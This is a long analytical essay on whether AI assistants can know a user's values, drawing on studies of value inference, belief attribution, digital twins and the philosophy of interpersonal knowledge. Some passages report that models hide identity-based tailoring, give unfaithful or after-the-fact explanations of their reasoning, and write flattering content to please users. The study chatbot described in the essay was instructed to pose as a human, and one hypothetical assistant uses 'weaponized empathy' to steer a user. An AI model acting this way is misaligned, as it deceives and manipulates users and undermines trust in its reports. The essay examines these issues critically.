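When asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models rarely revealed these assumptions, naming the stereotyped group no more than 2 per cent of the time. Even when users stated their gender at the start, the probe on Llama still assigned the wrong one in up to 38.6 per cent of cases after they mentioned interests associated with another gender. These models are small by today's standards and the conversations came from templates, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants. But the experiment does show that a model can repeat a fact correctly when asked while a stereotype shapes its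 other replies.

The way to test a line in a memory file is to rerun the conversation without the messages that should support it. If the line about independence still appears without the messages about the door, the kettle and the carer, the system was guessing. Fierro and colleagues describe a similar test for factual questions, in which researchers discard correct answers that a model could also give without the critical part of the question.

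This test shows only that the line depends on her words, which may not depend on her values in the expected way. She might have typed that her father had always run his own life even if she didn't admire him for it. In that case, a line based on that sentence alone depends on what she typed but not on what she values. Her remarks about the door, the kettle and the carer are better evidence together than any one of them alone, because someone who didn't care about his independence would be unlikely to make all three.

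The evidence itself can also be right only by luck. Her brother might say in an email that he is only guessing, but thinks she cares about their father's independence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with explanations that reached the right answer through guesswork or a vague memory. On two of three measures, these explanations made the models slightly more confident, much as sound evidence did. Both models are now old, and the questions concerned science, trivia and arithmetic. Still, a system that treats a guess as testimony could store the brother's remark as a fact about her.

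### How the verdict depends on the definition

Fierro and colleagues worked out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would each require of a language model. The table applies these definitions to the true line about independence, both when the assistant based it on the stereotype and when it based it on her messages. We assume here that the assistant has beliefs, or something close enough.

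| Knowledge is | Line written from the stereotype | Line written from her messages |
|---|---|---|
| true belief that coheres with the system's other beliefs | Yes, if the rest of what it believes about her fits | Yes, on the same condition |
| justified true belief | Yes, if any rationale will do; no, if the rationale must be what produced the line | Yes |
| whatever is in the system's "knowledge bank" | Yes, if the memory file counts as one | Yes, on the same condition |
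| true belief that comes from aiming at the truth | No | Yes, if no other aim produced the line |
| true belief that supports correct and relevant predictions | Yes, if the assistant draws the right conclusions from it | Yes, on the same condition |

Most of the definitions count a lucky guess as knowledge. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who defended the first definition, thought that it excluded guesses because a real belief belongs to a system of beliefs. But stereotypes also form systems. An assistant could assume that the woman is devoted, anxious and short of time, as well as keen on her father's independence, and these assumptions would fit together.

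The coherence requirement is also very strict. Fierro and colleagues take it to require that a model believe everything that follows from a claim and nothing that contradicts it. In their example, a small Llama 3 model correctly answered that platypuses are mammals, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. On the first definition, it therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals. By that standard, people know very little as well. The model did meet the last definition, which requires only probable success on relevant matters.

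The justification requirement has the opposite weakness. Fierro and colleagues accept a rationale that the model supplies afterwards, as long as its steps are correct. If the woman asks why her file mentions independence, an assistant that wrote the line from a stereotype could search her later messages and cite the remark about the kettle. That rationale would be sound, even though it isn't why the assistant wrote the line. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier findings that models do not disclose that they tailor their answers to a user's apparent identity, and that they tend to explain their own reasoning unfaithfully.

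Under the fourth definition, from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, and the knower must reach the truth because of that virtue. This rules out the belief based on a stereotype, which was right by accident. The definition is also hard to apply to software, because developers train assistants both to be accurate and to please users. An assistant might write "values her father's independence" partly because it is pleasant to read about oneself, even when her messages contain good evidence for it.

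Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, about the definitions. The virtue definition had the most support, from 62 per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists. Eighty-four per cent of the philosophers rejected the idea of a knowledge bank. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes, compared with 31 and 34 per cent of the computer scientists. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory, including 55 per cent of the computer scientists. The survey dates from 2024, so these views may not apply to today's models.

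Whether the assistant knows the woman's values depends as much on whether it has beliefs as on how knowledge is defined. If Shanahan's description of BOT still fits the assistant, it knows nothing about her under any definition that requires belief. Cappelen and Dever would credit it with beliefs from the start, leaving open whether the line is true and how it got there. On Dennett's view, whether it believes the line depends on whether the line guides what it does about locked doors and bank accounts. A machine could in principle pass that test and also meet the requirement that the line depend on what she has said and done. An assistant that did both would know that she values her father's independence, in the sense that a careful social worker might know it from case notes.

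### When she is mistaken

To know her perspective, the assistant must also keep track of her false beliefs as hers, because an observer who gets her beliefs wrong will tend to get her values wrong too. Suppose she is certain that her father will not be allowed to leave once he moves into a home. This is normally untrue for a man who can make his own decisions, but it explains a great deal about what she has written. Given that belief, her resistance to a month's trial looks like concern for his freedom. If the assistant replaced her belief with the correct one, her resistance would look like indecision or reluctance to spend money.

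Researchers at Stanford and Duke built a test called KaBLE that includes a very simple version of this task. A user states, "I believe that X", and then asks, "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation answered correctly only 54.4 per cent of the time when the belief was false. When the false belief belonged to a third person, they were correct 80.7 per cent of the time.

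The journal version covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the study, models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user stated it as her own. For third-person beliefs the drop was only 1.6 per cent. So the newer models could distinguish what is true from what somebody thinks, and failed mainly when the belief was the user's. They tended to correct her instead of answering her question.

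The size of the problem depends heavily on the wording. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten open models on the same task with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt" it reversed, and the models did 14 points better on false claims. The five largest models, examined separately, coped well when users said they were 0 to 80 per cent confident, but at 100 per cent, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 per cent, depending on the model. Users who said they were certain were therefore among those whose false beliefs these models were least likely to acknowledge.

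Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to models judging whether the claim is true instead of answering the question asked. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43 per cent of responses mainly checked the facts. Those responses were right on 25.1 per cent of false claims, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest. An instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent across four ordinary expressions of belief, and an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2 per cent. The models could therefore do the task, but often checked the facts instead. Nguyen and Salim did not test the closed models behind the leading assistants, which may behave differently.

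These results are weak evidence for or against knowledge. Cappelen and Dever warn against concluding that a system has no mind because it makes odd mistakes, since children make them constantly. A good score wouldn't prove much either, because the right answer in this task is always yes, and a program that printed "yes" to everything would get full marks. A better test would check whether the assistant uses the woman's false belief to explain what she does next, for instance by connecting her fear that her father could never leave with her reluctance about the trial stay.

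Switching off fact-checking altogether would not help her either. Nguyen and Salim caution that the instruction that improves these scores could also suppress corrections that users need. She needs the assistant to tell her that her father could come home whenever he chose, because she may then find that she has no objection to the trial.

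## How accurately systems infer values from typed conversation

To measure how often a system is right about someone's values, researchers need a separate record of them. They usually have people fill in a questionnaire about themselves, because the assistant's memory file, which the software wrote, isn't independent evidence. A language model then tries to predict each person's answers from what that person has typed. Many correct predictions would not prove that the model knows the person, since it could be right by luck or from a stereotype. But if it is usually wrong, there is little reason to think it knows the person's values.

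### Nineteen values and 57 statements

The questionnaire in the fullest study of this kind comes from Shalom Schwartz, whose definition of a value this account has used from the start. According to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, his theory had ten basic values in 1992 and nineteen from 2012, and researchers have tested it in more than 80 countries. The nineteen fall into four groups, which *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* sets out:

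- openness to change, which includes independence of thought and action, excitement and pleasure
- self-transcendence, which includes caring for people close to you, being dependable, justice, tolerance and protecting nature
- self-enhancement, which includes achievement, wealth, power over others and "face", meaning one's public image
- conservation, which includes safety, tradition, obeying rules, humility and not upsetting people

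The Revised Portrait Value Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR, has three statements for each value, 57 in all. Each statement describes an imaginary person of the respondent's gender, for example "It is important to her to care for nature". The respondent rates how much this person is like her, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so the scoring compares each person with herself:

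centred score = average of the value's three ratings − average of all 57 ratings

Suppose one woman averages 5.0 on caring for people close to her and 4.5 over the whole questionnaire. Her centred score for caring is the difference, +0.5. Another woman averages 4.5 on caring but only 3.5 overall, so her centred score is +1.0. The second woman rated caring lower, but it stands out more among her values.

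The questionnaire measures values imperfectly. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, the reliability of the nineteen scores, which reflects how consistent the three ratings for each value are, ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for protecting nature, where 1 would be perfect. The questionnaire also measures values only in general terms. The woman choosing a care home would probably score high on being dependable, which fits her promise to her mother. But the statements about independence concern her own freedom, not her father's, and none covers how much of his safety she would trade for his freedom. A system could therefore predict all 57 of her ratings without showing which home she should choose.

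### A month of chat with Day

Yun and colleagues tested how well a model could infer people's values from casual conversation. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional contacts. Each person filled in the PVQ-RR, a values questionnaire, and texted a chatbot called Day in at least eight sessions of five minutes or more. On average, participants sent 159 messages over 24 days. They wrote about exam stress, Thai food, a rodeo and whether to finish a PhD.

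Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to act as a good friend, claim to have a body and never identify itself as an AI. They left any mention of extracting values out of the instructions because they wanted values to emerge from ordinary talk. However, before each session a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, processed the earlier messages and wrote Day a strategy for the next chat, so the software was steering conversations that may have felt casual to the participants. One version of the prompt for this step included a question about the user's "core motivations, fears, values".

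In a long interview afterwards, participants rated a map of topics that a model had extracted from their chats and connected to areas of life such as work and leisure. They gave the map an average of 3.95 out of 5 for representing their values accurately. They also rated answers that a model had written in their place to questions about wealth, community and friendship. Finally, they compared their own questionnaire results with results Gemini had produced by filling in all 57 ratings as if it were them and explaining each one.

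Gemini's rating was identical to the participant's 30.1 per cent of the time and within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, where 1 would mean the two orderings were the same and about 0 would mean they were unrelated. Yun and colleagues call the agreement moderate and present the figures as descriptive benchmarks, since they mainly wanted to learn how people experience such a system.

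### How much agreement chance would produce

If the participant and the model each picked a number from 1 to 6 at random, they would match exactly 16.7 per cent of the time (6 of 36 possible pairs), and would match exactly or differ by one point 44.4 per cent of the time (16 of 36). The rates of 30.1 and 63.6 per cent look fairly good against this baseline.

Most statements in value questionnaires describe things that many people approve of, so the ratings bunch towards the upper middle of the scale instead of spreading evenly across it. Suppose that 10 per cent of ratings are 2s, 20 per cent are 3s, 30 per cent are 4s, 30 per cent are 5s and 10 per cent are 6s. If the model's ratings had the same spread but no connection with the person's, 24 per cent would still match exactly and 64 per cent would be within one point. A program that printed 4 every time would be within one point 80 per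 cent of the time. These proportions are invented, and the real ones differ from value to value, but they show that a model could get 63.6 per cent of ratings within one point even if its ratings had no connection with the person's.

Weighted kappa, which Yun and colleagues also report for each value, is a better guide. It corrects for chance agreement and penalises large misses more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The highest figures were 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement, and the average over all nineteen values is about 0.25. For independence of thought, the model was within one point 74.6 per cent of the time, yet kappa was 0.01. Nearly everyone said that forming their own opinions mattered to them, and the model predicted this for nearly everyone, which probably explains why its predictions were usually close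 but did not distinguish one participant from another.

The rank correlation has a similar weakness. Most people rank caring for family and friends above having power over others, so a model that gave everybody the same typical ranking would score well above zero.

The model tended to overestimate how much participants valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think this bias probably came from its training data. The model also linked some remarks to the wrong values. One woman had written "as if I'm embarrassed to exist", and the model gave her a 6 for wanting never to be shamed, with 95 per cent confidence. She had given herself a 3, because she doesn't much care what other people think of her. The model also cited another participant's lunch of cheap kebab as evidence that he did not care about being wealthy.

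These results come from 20 people with an average age of 23, many of whom had just moved to another country or started a degree or a job. The figures for each value are based on about 60 pairs of ratings. If the model does underestimate tradition, it might be less accurate for older or more religious users, who were scarce in this group.

### Silence read as indifference

One statement in the questionnaire is about whether it matters to a person that his country is secure and stable. P6, a participant in the study by Yun and colleagues, had rated it 5. The model, answering as P6, rated it 2 and gave the explanation that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats with Day.

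Silence about a topic is strong evidence of indifference only if someone who cared would probably have mentioned it. Suppose that 60 per cent of people care about national security, and that in a month of chat about food and exams, 5 per cent of those who care would mention it and 1 per cent of the others would. If a person never mentions it, the estimated chance that they care should fall only from 60 per cent to 59. The woman's silence about gardens would be more informative, because she has spent weeks comparing a home that has a garden with one that doesn't.

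The study's prompt made this mistake likely because it required a rating from 1 to 6 for every statement and did not offer "no evidence" as an answer. *Value Faces* (2026), which also rates people's values from their chats, has the model enter −1 when a conversation contains no evidence for or against a value, and excludes those entries when comparing ratings. This remedy is simple, but the model must still recognise when it has no evidence.

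Centring subtracts a person's overall average from each score, so an error in one value shifts all the others. If a model wrongly gives one of the nineteen values an average of 2 instead of 5, the overall average falls by 3/19, or about 0.16, and the centred scores of the other eighteen values rise by that amount. If it does this to five values, the others rise by about 0.8. The values a person happens to talk about would then look more important to her than they are.

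Privacy settings can cause the same kind of omission. Claude's notes, for example, leave out a user's religion by default. If software filled in the questionnaire for the woman from notes that left out her religion, it might give a low rating to following religious customs.

*PersonaMem-v3*, a test for recommendation software, treats silence more carefully. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used more than a million records of social media activity, nearly 64 per cent of which were skipped posts. A user may skip a post because they dislike it or because they are busy, so the researchers infer nothing from a single skip and count skips as dislike only when many similar ones occur close together. They add a lasting preference to a user's profile only after the equivalent of at least 20 supporting actions, such as likes, or many more if the evidence is indirect.

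Indirect evidence can also lead to the right answer. For another participant, P3, the model rated the statement about a secure country 5, matching his own rating, although he had not discussed the subject either. It inferred this from his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school, whereas P6's chats contained no such indirect evidence.

P6's reaction is more worrying than the wrong rating. When he read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output. In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended reversed opinions that they took to be their own, but P6 began to side with the model even though he could see that he had given a 5 and the model a 2. The explanation only restated that the subject hadn't come up, so it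 gave him no new reason to doubt his rating, though he may have given a 5 only because it seemed the respectable answer.

Other participants gained something when the model's scores differed from their own. One woman gave caring for nature a 5, and the model gave it a 2. She said she cares a lot but isn't doing much about it, a distinction the questionnaire does not capture.

### Why many participants were convinced

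The participants rated four versions of the answers a model wrote in their place, without knowing which version was which. One was based on their chats, one only on their nineteen questionnaire scores, one on random scores, and one on the opposite of the views the model inferred they held. The ratings ran from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

| Basis of the answer | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Questions the participant had written |
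|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with Day | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The chat version beat the random one by 1.1 to 1.6 points, so it must have contained something that participants recognised. But the ratings combined what an answer said with how it sounded, and more comments were about style than anything else. One participant recognised her "exact words". The version based on nineteen numbers scored nearly as well without participants' wording to draw on, so these ratings don't show that a month of chat taught the model much more about people's opinions than those numbers contained.

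Participants also saw two charts of their values, again unlabelled, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's ratings. Fifteen of the 20 said the questionnaire chart described them better, and five chose the model's. One of the five realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another attributed her result to her habit of choosing the middle of the scale, which she thought was common among Koreans. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore have come from inaccurate questionnaire answers.

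By the end of a long interview, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values, and seven agreed that the systems can have them. An average kappa of about 0.25 would not have convinced many people by itself, but the participants had also read explanations written in the first person and in their own style. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive language can sway such judgements, and that the judgements measure perceived rather than actual alignment.

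They warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system's replies sound caring and understanding but serve to steer the user or draw information out of her. An assistant that had noted how seriously the woman takes her promise could tell her that only the more expensive home would honour it, using an accurate picture of her values against her interests. The picture might not even need to be accurate, as long as she believed the assistant understood her.

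People also use what they know about each other. Yun and colleagues reply that human motives such as affection or status are familiar, and that a manipulative friend risks their reputation, whereas a user cannot inspect the aims built into a system's training. The point about secrecy is fair, though companies also have reputations to lose. The study did not test whether anyone could be manipulated in this way, but it did show how readily people talk to a program that poses as a friend. Participants averaged 3.3 hours of chat, though the rules required only 40 minutes. Seventeen of the 20 worried about companies using such technology to profile people's values.

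### Larger tests

Other studies have used many more people, real or simulated, though few have measured values as such. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 fictional users with over 20,000 preferences, most of which the users never state. A user might ask for help with an email that happens to reveal what she eats. The model then chooses among four reasonable replies, only one of which suits this user, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. OpenAI's leading models of 2025 scored between 37 and 48 per cent. They did no better when the researchers cut out long stretches of irrelevant conversation, which suggests that the models had trouble interpreting the clues rather than finding them.

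The models relied heavily on stereotypes, correctly identifying 48.9 per cent of preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user but only 33.0 per cent of those that went against it. When they had to distinguish the user's preferences from other people's, accuracy fell to 17.5 per cent. The woman's chats are full of her brother's opinions, and a model with this weakness could easily record some of them as hers. However, a small open model trained specifically for the task reached 55 per cent, so training can correct at least part of the weakness.

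The 2026 version, which started from social-media records, tested newer systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The best overall score was 53.7 per cent. On questions where understanding a user's deeper motivation would help, scores ranged from 42 to 66 per cent. GPT-5.5 had inferred these motivations from the records, so a system can score well on these questions by agreeing with GPT-5.5, even if both are wrong about the person.

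The strongest results come from people who talked about themselves at length. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. A model then predicted how each person had answered a long-running American survey on politics, religion, family and other subjects. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports these results on 150 questions:

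| Basis of the prediction | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age and party | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's answers to other questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Garg reads such scores as a share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling. If the floor is the most common answer and the ceiling is people's own consistency, the interview closes half of the gap, the combined material about two-thirds, and demographic facts only 5 per cent. This is clear evidence that a model can learn things about an individual from her own words, beyond what is typical of people like her. The model didn't need the full two-hour interview, since accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent with 80 per cent of the transcript removed.

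The same material did not help to predict what people did with money. Participants also played five economic games for real stakes, in which they could share with a stranger or keep more for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interview and survey answers missed by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for predictions from demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. If values guide choices, this is a serious gap. The interviews recorded what people said they cared about, which may not match how they behave when generosity costs them money.

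*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports more discouraging results from a large study of "digital twins", which are language models given a person's data so that they can answer as that person. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing news, the researchers compared the twins' answers with the people's own, using a score where 1 means that every answer was identical. The twins scored 0.748, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. A twin given only fourteen demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not significantly different from the full twin.

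Earlier results for the same twins seemed much better, but Peng and colleagues point out that nobody had compared them with predictions based on demographics alone. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins had predicted their owners' answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy, which was 87.7 per cent of the accuracy the owners achieved when they answered the same questions again.

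They also report a low correlation of 0.20 between the twins' answers and the owners'. This figure is calculated across people on a single question, so it measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also give high answers. Other studies correlate a single person's answers with their twin's across many questions, which *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports as a separate measure. This second correlation tends to be higher because nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions. The first is the relevant one for a claim to know what is distinctive about a user.

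The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things and used models of different ages. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a general survey of attitudes, which covered many of the same subjects as the interviews, while the twin study tested its simulations on unfamiliar tasks. In their latest version, Park and colleagues repeat one of the twin study's checks and find that demographic simulations agree more with a generic person (75 per cent) than with the individual they represent (61 per cent). Simulations given the interview and survey answers agree more with the individual (73 per cent) than with the generic person (64 per cent). Detailed material can therefore make a prediction more individual, but a system that has a lot of data about someone may still be basing its answers on her age and party.

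Writing that people did not produce for a researcher seems to be a poorer source. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer samples did not reliably reduce the error. The models did best with people who scored near the middle of each trait, for whom a guess near the middle is nearly right. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old. An earlier study of personality and written text by Piastra and Catellani, as described in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40 and that the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

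The woman's chats fall somewhere between Facebook posts and a two-hour interview as evidence of her values. She writes at length about something that matters to her and gives her reasons, but she covers only one part of her life.

### How well people do

People do not always give the same answer twice, so no system should be expected to match every answer. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants who retook the survey two weeks later gave the same answer to 79.5 per cent of the questions. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have misread a question or had no settled view.

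This is why researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that the well-known 85 per cent figure from the first version of the interview study is a ratio of this kind, not the share of answers the model got right. The ratio can make a model look more accurate than it is. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75 per cent by the same calculation (59.3 divided by 79.5).

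A system can predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them, so people's consistency is not a strict upper limit on a system's accuracy. Suppose someone gives her real opinion on a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a system that knew her real opinion would match her answer 90 per cent of the time. Yun and colleagues report no second round of their questionnaire, so it is unclear how far their 30.1 per cent falls below the participants' own consistency.

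Family members provide another comparison, because doctors often ask them what a patient who can't speak would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues that combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who decide for a patient). Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The predictions were right 68 per cent of the time. In a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median agreement was 71 per cent, and half of the results lay between 64 and 75 per cent.

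These figures do not show that relatives are better judges than the model that matched 30.1 per cent of ratings, because the relatives usually had two answers to choose from and the model had six. Accuracy figures also need to be compared with chance. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted decisions about treatment for a stroke and were right 76.5 per cent of the time overall, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged only from −0.02 to 0.18. They were right 96 per cent of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have done slightly better. Software that predicted patients' wishes would need the same comparison.

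Knowing someone for a long time does not prevent these mistakes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside, and suggests that partners may also differ in how much risk they accept. The woman might likewise be sure that her father would hate to leave his kitchen because she would hate it, and an assistant that relied on her account would repeat her error.

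The evidence is mixed on whether families predict a patient's wishes better when they have discussed them beforehand. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that, in the review that arrived at 68 per cent, surrogates did not do significantly better if they had had such discussions or if the patient had chosen them. *I Wish I Knew* adds that these discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. Surrogates may become more confident without becoming more accurate, and the same could happen to a user who has read a fluent account of her own values.

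Two older studies in the dementia review had contrary results. In a 1994 study, surrogates who had discussed patients' preferences with them were markedly more accurate. In a 1997 study, surrogates who listened while the patient discussed his values with a researcher predicted his choices better than those who had not listened. The 1997 study had only 60 pairs, but it suggests that what families talk about, and whether anyone listens, may matter more than whether the subject has come up.

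## How knowing a person differs from knowing facts about them

A biographer can know thousands of facts about a man who died before she was born, including what he paid for his first house and which of his letters he regretted. She might predict his opinions better than his children could, but she wouldn't say that she knew him. His children did know him, even if they would have guessed wrong about the medical treatment he wanted, as close relatives often do.

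Tests of accuracy therefore cannot establish that an assistant knows a person. An assistant might predict every answer the woman in the care-home case would give to a questionnaire about her values and still not know her as her sister does. Philosophers call the sister's kind of knowledge *interpersonal knowledge*.

Many languages have separate verbs for the two kinds of knowing. Spanish speakers use *saber* for facts and *conocer* for people, and German speakers use *wissen* and *kennen*. English uses "know" for both, but Matthew Benton, in *Epistemology Personalized* (2017), shows that the verb works differently in each use. If Mark knows Sue personally, and Sue chairs the department, then Mark knows the chair, even if he has no idea that she holds the post. But if Mark only knows who Sue is, he may not know who the chair is.

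### What it takes to know someone

Benton distinguishes three grades of personal involvement. In the first, someone learns facts about a person from reports, as a biographer does. In the second, he learns by perceiving her, perhaps through a camera or a microphone, and may notice things that are hard to describe, such as how she speaks. He can do all this without interacting with her. In the third, he treats her as a "you". He offers her some of his own thoughts, words, attitudes or emotions, and he attends to hers, or at least mostly intends to.

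Perception alone is not enough, as one of Benton's examples shows. Juan and Julia have sat in the same large committee meetings for years. Each has heard the other speak and knows the other's name, job and much else, but they have never addressed each other individually. They don't know each other personally. Benton proposes that one person knows another only if:

1. the two have had reciprocal contact, in which each affected the other;
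2. the first person treated the second as a "you" in that contact; and
3. the second person treated the first as a "you".

If Maud and Jim write to each other and neither letter arrives, they meet the second and third conditions but not the first. The contact doesn't have to be face to face, since pen pals can know each other, so an assistant isn't ruled out because it communicates by text. These conditions are only necessary. Benton doubts anyone can give a complete set of sufficient ones, so a system that met all three might still not know its user.

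Benton adds that interpersonal knowledge is *symmetrical*, so nobody can know a person who doesn't know them in return. One may know the other much better, but "I know Beth, but she doesn't know me" sounds wrong. Symmetry also explains why people say "I knew her well" of a dead friend but still say "I know that she loved cats", since facts about her can still be known but she cannot. He relies less on this claim in his later *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations* (2025), where he notes that it is enough for his purposes if typical cases are symmetrical.

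The later paper also argues that no particular fact about a person is essential to knowing them. A shopkeeper called James and a girl called Lydia become friendly over her many visits to buy sweets. Neither knows that he is her father. When Lydia says that she never knew her father, she is wrong, because she knows James. If Benton is right, a system's score on a values questionnaire has no direct bearing on whether it knows the person. A better memory would give the system more facts about a user, but that alone would not bring it closer to knowing her as her sister does.

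Bonnie Talbert, whose 2015 account Benton compares with his own, focuses more on what it takes to know someone *well*. She says that people build "shared worlds" through what they do together, and that how well they know each other depends on how broad and deep those interactions are. Much of this knowledge is skill in dealing with one particular person. The woman's sister may have learned to raise the subject of their father only after supper, without ever putting this into words. An assistant could acquire some of that skill, for example by learning to give this user the costs before offering sympathy.

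Talbert also requires sincerity, and writes that "the other must consent to be known". This condition is hard for an assistant with access to email to meet. The woman may have agreed to connect her inbox months ago, but she never told the assistant about her quarrel with her brother, which it found in a message he wrote. If her sister had learned of the quarrel by opening the woman's post, she would know one more fact, but nobody would say the sisters had become closer.

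### Knowledge that both people share

Naomi Eilan, in *Knowing and understanding other minds*, explains why being told something differs from finding it out. Someone who sees a colleague crying can learn that he is sad without his knowing that she has noticed. But if a woman tells a friend that she is frightened, and the friend takes this in, then the friend knows how she feels and both know that they share this knowledge. Eilan suggests that this kind of face-to-face communication is the foundation of people's understanding of other minds, as an alternative to the usual view that people observe behaviour and either perceive or infer the mental state behind it.

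On Eilan's account, one person can't make another a "you" on her own. Someone at a dull meeting may look across at a colleague to see whether she is bored, or to catch her eye. In the second case, they are aware of each other as "you" only if the colleague looks back in the same way. Eilan therefore uses "communication" in an older sense, of being in touch with someone. A shopper who shouts to a man that he is spilling sugar has given him information, but she is in touch with him only if he responds by addressing her.

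An assistant's memory can disrupt such shared knowledge. The woman may assume the assistant still has what she told it on Tuesday when the software kept no note of it, or the assistant may have her brother's email without her realising. Friends also forget things and hear gossip, but she can usually find out what they know by asking them. She can ask the assistant too, but its answer may be incomplete.

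Eilan also draws on the philosopher D. W. Hamlyn, who held that knowing people requires personal feelings towards them, of a kind that can matter morally. She connects this with gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. Benton's conditions are weaker. They allow for cold and even manipulative relationships, and he treats respect and care as something people can add to knowing each other. On his account, a conman and his victim know each other personally, although most of what she believes about him is false.

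### Whether this is knowledge at all

Katalin Farkas agrees that knowing people is more than knowing facts about them, but she denies that the extra part is knowledge. Her *Objectual knowledge* (2019) had already questioned whether there is a separate kind of knowledge of things, as opposed to truths. In *The Lives of Others* (2023), she discusses the film of the same name, in which an East German secret policeman listens in on a writer's most private conversations and comes to care about him, though they never meet. Farkas argues that the agent learns the same sort of things in the same way as a friend would, since he too can hear joy or despair in the writer's voice. Unlike a friend, he takes no part in the conversation, which she regards as an emotional and social difference.

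She compares knowing a person with "knowing" someone in the biblical sense. People learn things about each other through sex, but the phrase refers to the act, not to what they learned. Similarly, a man who says "I knew a girl in school who kept snakes" may remember everything about her, but he uses the past tense because they no longer meet.

Benton has a case that might show otherwise. Jill and Sam have the same evidence about whether Tom will keep a commitment. When the time comes, Tom hasn't done it. Benton thinks that Jill, who knows Tom personally, can reasonably go on believing for a while that he will, even if Sam can't. If so, knowing Tom affects what Jill may believe, as knowledge does. But Jill's extra patience may be loyalty, which can be admirable in a friend without making her belief better supported. I find Farkas's explanation simpler, though it doesn't make the relationship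 less important.

Cotton, in *The Problem With Who I Know*, goes further and argues that "I know her" is neither true nor false. People who say it express approval of their understanding of her and of their relationship with her. On this view, a user who says "it really knows me" reports no fact about the assistant, so nobody could prove her wrong. But people seem to make mistakes about whom they know. Cotton counts a fan's claim to know a celebrity as an incorrect use of "know", which is hard to explain if the claim only expresses how the fan feels.

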